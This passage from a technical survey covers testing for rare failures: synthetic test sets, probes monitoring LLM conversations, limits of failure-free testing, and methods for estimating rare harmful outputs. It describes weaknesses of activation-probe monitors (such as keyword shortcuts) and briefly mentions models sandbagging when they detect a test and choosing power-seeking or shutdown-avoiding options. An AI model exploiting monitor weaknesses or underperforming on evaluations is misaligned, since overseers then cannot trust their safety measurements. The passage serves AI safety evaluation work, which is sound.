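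Several of the same researchers described a program that simulates such patients in *Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* (Alsentzer, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023). The program starts with a disease from a medical database and gives the patient each symptom with the probability recorded for that disease. It then deletes each symptom with a probability of 70% and makes some of the remaining ones vaguer, for example by changing "arachnodactyly" to "long fingers". It also adds unrelated complaints that are common at the patient's age, and genes that look suspicious but are not the cause. The team simulated twenty patients for each of 2,134 diseases, or 42,680 in total.

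*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes a simpler approach. The researchers started with one standard case per disease, taken from a database of symptoms. They created more cases by interpolating between random pairs and by replacing some symptoms with vaguer or unrelated ones.

Alsentzer and colleagues also checked their simulated patients against real ones. Existing gene-ranking methods performed about equally well on the two groups, except in the easiest category. The team then trained a random forest to distinguish 121 real patients from 2,420 simulated ones with the same diseases, and it was 94.9% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret because labeling every patient as simulated would be 95.2% accurate. The forest relied on symptom terms that were almost absent from one group and uncommon in the other, which the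 team attributed to quirks in how the real patients' symptoms were recorded.

Such quirks do little harm to a program that ranks genes within one patient, because the right and wrong answers come from the same record. But they could badly mislead a classifier trained with simulated patients as positives and real people as negatives.

### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Developers want probes that can monitor conversations with little computation, but they have few labelled examples of the conversations that matter most. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which an AI model's output could do significant harm, such as requests for medical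 advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, using activations from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

The AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test conversations but averaged about 0.916 on six other datasets chosen to resemble a deployed model's inputs. The chance that a random negative outranks a random positive therefore rose from less than 1% to about 8%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

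The move from synthetic to real text explains only part of the drop, since the six datasets also differ from the training data in subject and length, and one of them is itself synthetic. The real gap could be larger, because the team removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, and a deployed monitor would have to handle them. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe that copied its misjudgements would still be scored as correct. On a sample of the test conversations, the researchers' own labels agreed with GPT-4o's 87% of the time.

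Some of the probe's mistakes came from shortcuts in the synthetic text. A classifier that only counted words was 89% accurate on the training data, even after the team removed conversations dominated by telltale words. The probe flagged a harmless question about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

The synthetic conversations were still valuable for training. Adding as few as 32 conversations from the test sources improved the probes, and training on both synthetic and source conversations worked better than training on source conversations alone, even when there were 256 source conversations. The team could establish this because it tested each probe on conversations from outside the synthetic set.

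### Kinds that do not stand in for one another

The number of synthetic conversations needed to train a probe depends on its target. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compared three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these and tested them on fourteen separate datasets, each representing one kind of conversation. For instruction-following, one dataset contrasted proper answers with needless refusals, and another contrasted proper answers with replies that ignored a newly supplied document.

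In the table, the saturation point is the number of conversations beyond which doubling never raised the AUROC by more than 0.01. It comes from probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B model. The probes were trained on conversations written to fit a description of the kinds of conversation in the test.

| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation point | 110–170 | 110–350 | 350 to over 590 |
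| Conversations of the tested kind needed for half the improvement | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Share of the improvement achieved without the tested kind | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others, synthetic conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others, conversations from the test sources | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A probe learned any single kind of conversation about as quickly for all three targets. The targets differed in how well training on one kind transferred to the others. Training on one kind of high-stakes situation transferred well to the rest. But with conversations from the test sources, a probe trained on one kind of instruction-following was only slightly better than guessing on the others. Checkervarty estimated that this difference in transfer explains 79% of the gap in data needs between instruction-following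 and the other targets for synthetic conversations, and 66% for conversations from the test sources.

Adding more synthetic conversations did not make up for their poor quality. When Checkervarty trained a probe on synthetic conversations of the same kind as those in the test, the probe's AUROC levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. When the training conversations came from the same source as the test, it reached 0.99 or 1.00. When the language models generating the conversations received only a general description of instruction-following, the average AUROC was only 0.71 even with 590 conversations.

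The study covers only three targets, so the exact numbers may not carry over to others. The probes also needed more than synthetic data. Checkervarty decided when to stop training by checking them on 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations from the same sources as the tests, which a builder with only a handful of real positives could not do.

The results on instruction-following are also a reason for caution in testing. Suppose an investigator knows one courier in detail and has a language model write a thousand variations on his phone records. If the classifier's results on these variations have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for grouped positives they provide about as much information as two independent couriers. Even that estimate is too high, because it treats the known courier as a random draw from all couriers. If other couriers work in a way nobody has noticed, the variations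 do not test whether the classifier can detect them.

### When a synthetic test set is useful

Synthetic positives are well suited to covering known but rare subgroups. Alsentzer and colleagues had only five real patients with a known disease caused by a gene not previously linked to any disease, but they could simulate 835. They tested each category separately and found that the programs best at discovering new disease genes were relatively poor at diagnosing patients with known ones, a weakness that did not show in the average over all patients.

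That average would also have been misleading because the simulated patients were a different mix from the real ones. The easiest category made up 85% of the simulated patients but 58% of the real ones, and the hardest made up 1% of the simulated patients but 11% of the real ones. To get an overall figure, an evaluator has to weight each category's result by its share of real patients, as in stratified sampling.

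Synthetic positives are also useful for regression tests, which check that a new version of a system can still do what the old one could. If a detector caught 95% of a fixed synthetic set last month and catches 70% after retraining, it has probably lost some ability, even if neither figure matches its sensitivity to real positives.

A synthetic test can also give a rough upper limit on performance, provided that real positives are at least as hard to detect. Suppose a detector catches only 30% of simulated couriers who follow the textbook pattern. It is unlikely to do better on real couriers who are trying to hide, so the builder can reject it without using up real test positives. A high synthetic score is not enough reason to accept a detector, because performance can drop on other data, as it did from 0.99 to 0.916 in the study by McKenzie and colleagues.

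Using a synthetic set to estimate sensitivity itself requires much more. The builder should make the test positives by a different method from the training positives, and should make matching negatives the same way as the test positives so that the classifier can't tell them apart by traces of the method. The builder also needs enough real positives of each kind to check that the classifier does about as well on them as on synthetic ones. Alsentzer and colleagues had 149 real patients for that comparison in their easiest category, but five in their smallest, enough to detect only a very large difference.

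Real and synthetic results should also be kept separate. If a classifier catches 950 of 1,000 synthetic couriers and three of ten real ones, its pooled sensitivity is 94%, even though it missed seven of the ten real couriers. Any real positive found later can also be used to check the generator. If it looks unlike anything the generator produces, the synthetic test has been missing at least one kind of target.

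## What a test with no observed failures shows

When a failure has never happened, engineers can test a detector on staged or simulated versions of it, but these do not show how often the real failure will occur. Engineers can measure that directly only by running the system and observing it over time.

If the system runs 10,000 trials without failing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test result is consistent with all of these rates. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10 million uses would take 30 million trials without a failure.

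### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

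In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long to show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is no higher than one in a billion.

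Engineers can also find faults, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate was 98% per input after one fix and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explained that progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

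### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars pose the same problem at a less extreme failure rate. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

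Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing a fatality rate 20% below the human one would take 225 years. These figures come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before the cars go on sale. A large enough fleet would gather the evidence quickly, but it would expose the public to the risk that the test is meant to measure.

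### How much the prior contributes

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test result with a *prior*, meaning what the engineer believed before the test. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and described the prior with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is

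((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

One way to represent complete ignorance is to set a to 1 and b to 0. The chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 clean hours, the engineer should therefore give even odds to another 1,000, and she would need to see a billion clean hours before giving even odds to a billion more.

A confident prior can produce a far stronger conclusion, but little of that conclusion comes from the test. When a is 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. To claim a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000, the engineer needs a b of 999,000. Before the test, she must therefore have already believed the median was 999,000 hours, and the test added only 0.1% of the final figure.

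A good track record does not justify such a strong prior. If a company's last ten products all met the requirement, and the engineer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92%. The 8% chance that it will not is far larger than a target of one in a billion. Even this calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone could confirm the old ones met the requirement.

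Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expected expert judgement to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Testing can make that judgement more useful. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, it would always fail, so the chance of failure on the first use could be about 1%. After 10,000 clean trials, a system that bad is no longer plausible, and the chance of failure on the next use is at most about 1 in 100,000. The trials have removed the concern that the system is far worse than the expert believes, but the final figure still depends on how good the expert's reasons are for being 99% sure.

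### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers can also count milder events that happen more often. In reply to the RAND calculation, the safety consultant Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016). He estimated that this would take about a million miles, or a year's driving by 100 cars, and argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. Human drivers have roughly 170 to 350 crashes for each death, depending on whether the count includes unreported ones. The argument works only if this ratio also holds for self-driving cars. A car that avoids minor crashes but occasionally hits a stationary lorry at full speed could crash less often than human drivers and still kill more people.

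Engineers can also measure how often each part fails and combine the rates using a model of the whole system. This works well for parts that wear out, but the model usually comes from the design, so it tends to leave out design mistakes.

A redundant system can be much more reliable than its parts if they fail independently, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can test that independence. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given run, and they fail independently, two will fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, but an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate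 the rate of joint failures more than 300-fold.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

A proof can establish that a program matches its specification. A computer can check each step of the proof, but it cannot check that the specification describes the real world correctly.

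Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would only slightly raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry took the more practical approach of telling engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs greater safety must have separate protection.

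### Predicting a failure that has never happened

The same limits apply to a classifier that predicts failures. Suppose an engineer wants warning of a turbine explosion and has records of 60 minor faults and 20 bearings she damaged on purpose, but none of an explosion. If the classifier flags 54 of the minor faults in a fair test, its sensitivity to minor faults is about 90%. Its sensitivity to explosions is unknown, and collecting more minor faults will not show what it is.

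The records are also likely to be unrepresentative. If engineers find and repair the frequent faults first, the classifier learns mostly from faults that the turbine no longer has, and the remaining faults are those rare enough to have escaped notice. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that a reliability model that is better at predicting common failures may be worse at predicting very rare ones, and that no feasible experiment can show whether it is. The engineer could therefore pick the wrong classifier by comparing results on minor faults.

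An engineer with no past turbine explosions to test on can get some indirect evidence by holding out each kind of minor fault from training in turn and testing the classifier on it. If a classifier trained on leaks and vibration also recognises overheating, it can detect at least one unfamiliar kind of fault. Physics may also give her a reason to trust a pressure alarm, if an explosion has to begin with rising pressure. But once the alarm is in use, its successes will be hard to confirm, because shutting down the turbine prevents the explosion that would have proved the alarm right.

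### Clean results from AI red-teaming

AI developers test models by *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change an evaluator's beliefs. Kaur compared two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an unacceptable harm rate p, and under the other it has a lower, acceptable rate rp. A run of n harmless trials multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by

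((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one, and the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, then seeing no failures on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by 0.07, so a 50% chance falls to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 0.77, and a 50% chance falls to 44%.

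Kaur's theorem turns this into a boundary. Suppose the evaluator can afford at most N trials and wants a clean result to multiply the odds by τ or less. This is possible only if p is greater than about

−ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Below that rate, a test within the budget can't provide strong enough evidence even if it finds no failures, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. The theorem assumes a fixed rule for scoring harm and roughly independent trials with the same harm rate. The table gives the number of failure-free trials needed when r is one half.

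| Unacceptable harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. Kaur concluded that clean results on existing benchmarks can be good evidence about common harms but not about rare catastrophic ones, for which developers may need other kinds of evidence. Kaur acknowledged that the mathematics is close to the rule of three. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and a developer who can generate and score 10 million trials automatically can bound failure rates a hundred times lower, if the trials are still independent.

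A small test often contains no failures even when the failure rate is above zero. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studied how small language models explained failures by making a software tool fail at random while they used it. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures (0.999⁵⁰). Mao ran 90 such sets at rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower, and none contained a failure. Mao had predicted that the models would react less to the rarest failures, and a graph of these sets would have appeared to confirm this even though the models had no failures to react to.

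Readers can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate only if they know the number of trials. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) audited zero and near-zero results that AI developers reported between January 2025 and August 2026.

| Developer | Selected result | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task |
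| Anthropic | 0 of 4 | Tasks, with 30 attempts at each |
| Google DeepMind | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each |
| Microsoft | 0% self-harm defects | No denominator in the claim |
| Amazon, xAI, Meta | Verbal claims of low risk or capability | No denominator in the claim |
| Mistral | No qualifying document found | None |

The upper limit on the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. For Anthropic's result, it is 53% if the trials are the four tasks and 2.5% if they are the 120 attempts. Neither limit is very informative about other tasks unless the four are a random sample of them. Singh favoured documents with a zero or near-zero count when selecting them for the audit, so the audit does not measure how common such reporting is. Developers may also have given the missing denominators elsewhere.

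### Independence and unchanged conditions

Independence is doubtful because evaluators often write many prompts from a few templates. If each template produces 25 prompts, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Mao's experiment may be a more extreme case. The sets at each failure rate shared a random seed, so they probably repeated the same 50 draws. If so, the 4,500 trials contained only 150 independent ones. That would explain why there were no failures, since 4,500 independent trials would have produced at least one failure about 91% of the time.

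The result also depends on what the evaluators look for and how they score it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the kind of risk named in the instructions affected the amount of harm elicited about as much as the choice of model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scored the same outputs using eight methods of judging harm. The choice of method changed the measured attack success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models seemed safer.

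Conditions also change after the test. Users bring new requests, attackers adapt, and developers connect the model to new tools. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 requests after release. A test of 10,000 prompts would miss the failure about 90% of the time. The model would fail about 100,000 times in 10 million uses, while the rule of three, applied to the test, would have given an upper limit of 3,000.

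Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to real users' requests. The comparison used ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Singh proved that an adversary can wait until a system passes its test and then cause harm without violating the test's statistical guarantee. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argued that aviation's one-in-a-billion target is only an analogy for AI, which lacks stable conditions, well-defined failures and data on how often those failures occur.

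### Searching instead of sampling

Red-teamers can study each response and adapt the next prompt to it, so they may quickly find a failure that random prompts would trigger once in a million trials. One failure that they can reproduce proves that the model is capable of it, no matter how many earlier trials found none.

An unsuccessful search is also evidence if the evaluator knows how well the search works. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because each prompt depends on the previous ones. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 9, about as much as after 4,400 clean random prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

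To estimate the search's 90% success rate, the evaluator has to try the search on models known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reported that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The rate could also be misleading if the model under evaluation detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

Adaptive search does not measure how often a failure will happen in use. If a red-teamer finds three failures in 200 attempts, the 1.5% failure rate depends on her skill and choice of prompts as well as on the model. Ordinary users might trigger the same failure once in 10 million requests, or much more often if someone publishes the prompt. Estimating that frequency requires a model of what users will ask and methods for estimating rates too low to measure by direct testing.

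## Estimating how often an AI model does something rare

Unlike a doctor or counter-terrorism officer, an evaluator studying a language model can give it the same prompt as often as she likes. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to probabilities it has just calculated. The same prompt can therefore produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer.

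If she has access to the model's internals, she can also read those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the model will write it once in a million attempts on average, and she can calculate this without seeing it happen.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking a single response to each request can miss harmful responses a model sometimes gives. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT test set. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them.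 For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

### One prompt or all prompts

The overall frequency of a model's harmful responses is the average of its chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, weighted by how often people send that prompt. The chance for any one prompt can therefore differ from the overall frequency.

Suppose users send a million different prompts, once each. If ten of the prompts have a 10% chance of a harmful response and the rest have none, the overall frequency of harmful responses is 1 in a million, the same as if every prompt had a 1 in a million chance. But someone who keeps repeating one of the ten prompts will get a harmful response after ten attempts on average. An evaluator who tests 1,000 random prompts will miss all ten about 99% of the time, however accurately she measures the chance for each prompt in her sample.

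She therefore has to deal with both rare responses to a given prompt and rare prompts. Most of the methods below address only one of the two.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the risk from untested prompts. They call the chance that a prompt produces the target behaviour its *elicitation probability*. In a large set of prompts, much of the risk often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as the set grows. They measured this rise in a small set and extrapolated it to a larger one.

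The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For many kinds of data, the highest scores approximately follow a straight line,

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The evaluator fits a and b to the ten highest scores in her test set. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, she sets the share to 1/n and solves for ψ.

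Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth highest is 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), which is roughly the maximum she would expect from 100 prompts. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, for a tenfold increase in prompts. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase will shrink the exponent by a quarter again, so the forecast maximum is about 1 in 32,000 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 2,400 for 100,000.

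The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen elicitation probability. It also gives the chance of at least one harmful response when each prompt is used once, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance that at least one prompt elicits the behavior can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, it is 63%.

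Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of these requests for each forecast, then compared it with the actual maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which they could calculate directly from the token probabilities.

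The forecast maximum was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the maximum 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This difference is important because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

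In a smaller test, the team sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of measuring the probability of a fixed phrase. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The team also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions and measured its probability of choosing options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the test set had raised that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, only slightly better than the 18 points for the bell curve.

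The main weakness is that ten prompts determine the whole forecast. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model respond harmfully half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted to ordinary prompts won't account for them. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude at most, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would have cost too much.

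### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to measure by sampling when harmful responses are very rare. Angell and colleagues reduced this cost by applying importance sampling to responses instead of to cases for labelling. The evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, and then weights each one to undo the alteration:

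estimated probability = average of h × (p / q),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, p is the probability that the original model would write that response, and q is the probability that the altered model would.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so once in five. If the alteration makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, each one has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model will contain about 100 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise.

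The saving in this example is 2,500-fold, but Angell and colleagues achieved only 10-fold to 20-fold. Real alterations make some harmful responses far more likely and others barely more likely, so the weights vary. Small differences also accumulate over a long response. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token response will differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000.

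The team made the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations. To keep the weights stable, they could blend its probabilities with the original's or let the original finish a response that the altered model had started. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. On StrongREJECT, estimates from 1,000 of the altered model's responses mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 of the original's. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent prompts, and it reduced sampling the most when the behaviour was rare.

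These tests do not check the very small estimates, some of which were below 1 in a billion. With 10,000 ordinary responses, the lowest nonzero rate the team could observe was 1 in 10,000. The team also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would therefore be included only if it happened to produce a harmful response, and the direct estimate would then be at least ten times too high.

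The results were also sensitive to wording. The team had a language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to other wordings of the same request.

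Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they divided the 7,725 rewrites at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of rewording familiar requests, which is probably easier than predicting the response to new kinds of request.

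### Training a model to produce the event

Shifting a model's activations may not be enough for events much rarer than 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator needs examples of the event to choose the shift. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead trained a copy of the model to produce the event, then used the copy for importance sampling.

Their analysis explains what a good copy has to do. If the copy produces the event with probability r, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

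(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where N is the number of responses sampled. D is zero if the copy makes every version of the event more likely by the same factor, and grows as those factors diverge. Training the copy harder raises r, but it may also raise D by making the copy repeat the few versions of the event it finds easiest.

The training therefore rewards the copy for moving towards the event and penalises it for departing from the original model. At first the copy almost never produces the event, so the reward is based on a related quantity that varies smoothly, such as the probability of a particular word at each step. The penalty increases when a few responses start to account for most of the total weight.

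The team tested the method on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with events that a computer can recognise exactly. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. This let them calculate accurate reference values without having to observe the event. At each step of an ordinary response, they recorded the probability that the token would come next, then added up these probabilities until the token first appeared. The average of this sum over many responses equals the probability of the event. Estimating a probability of 1 in a billion to within about 10% by direct sampling would have taken 100 billion responses.

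For GPT-2 Small, the table shows how many responses each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Direct sampling needed about 3/p responses, as the rule of three implies, because an estimate of zero counts as a failure. The first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Responses, direct sampling | Responses, after training | Saving in computing time, including training |
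|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| Three tokens in order | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 (slower) |
| Three tokens in any order | 1 in 5,100 | 15,100 | 384 | 0.23 (slower) |

Training a copy takes the same amount of compute for common and rare events, so the method is worth using only when direct sampling would take a very large amount. It also became less efficient when the event could happen in more ways. For single tokens in ten-token responses, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small.

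The most dangerous failure, which is hard to notice, occurs when the trained copy misses one of the ways the event can happen. Suppose a model leaks a password in two ways, with probabilities of 1 in 10 million and 9 in 10 million. If the copy has learned only the less common way, the estimate will settle near 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate. The weights will look stable and the confidence interval will be narrow, because the sample contains no examples of the more common way. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the observed weights cannot prove that the copy covers every way the event can happen. An evaluator could train several copies with different rewards and investigate any large disagreement, but all the copies might miss the same way.

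### Splitting promising responses

Splitting methods periodically pause the sampling and move effort to the cases that seem closest to the event, which avoids training a copy of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied this to half-written responses.

Suppose an evaluator starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and pauses them after a few words. Ten look like they may become toxic. She replaces those ten with 500 copies that share their total weight of 1%, so each copy has a weight of 1/50,000. She keeps about 500 of the other 990, which share the remaining 99% of the weight. The original model then continues all 1,000 responses, and she repeats the process at the next pause. If five of the 500 copies end up toxic and no other response does, the estimated probability is 5/50,000, or 1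 in 10,000.

Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is right on average no matter how the evaluator groups the responses, but poor grouping makes it less precise. If one of the responses that looked harmless turned out to be toxic, its weight of about 1/500 would raise the estimate twentyfold.

In the main test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and the rare event was a continuation that a classifier scored as highly toxic, which had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method was only 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. It grouped responses by the model's internal activations at first and by their toxicity scores later. Grouping by toxicity scores throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, probably because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic.

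In the same test, the spread of the estimates from Angell and colleagues' method implies that it was only about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling, far below the efficiency they had measured themselves. The efficiency of importance sampling evidently depends on the model, the prompt and how well the method is tuned. Liu and colleagues also ranked the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference value, but that value was based on only 13 toxic stories among about a million. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, so differences of a few per cent between the best methods mean little.

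Splitting has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. For another story, the team lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. From the old samples, a splitting method estimated 28.5 in 100,000, while Angell and colleagues' method estimated 12.1. The altered model had mostly produced the most toxic stories and few of the milder ones that now counted.

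Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to look for rare prompts instead of rare responses. Their models always choose the likeliest next token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The method sets a series of levels that lead towards the event and multiplies the chances of reaching each level from the one before:

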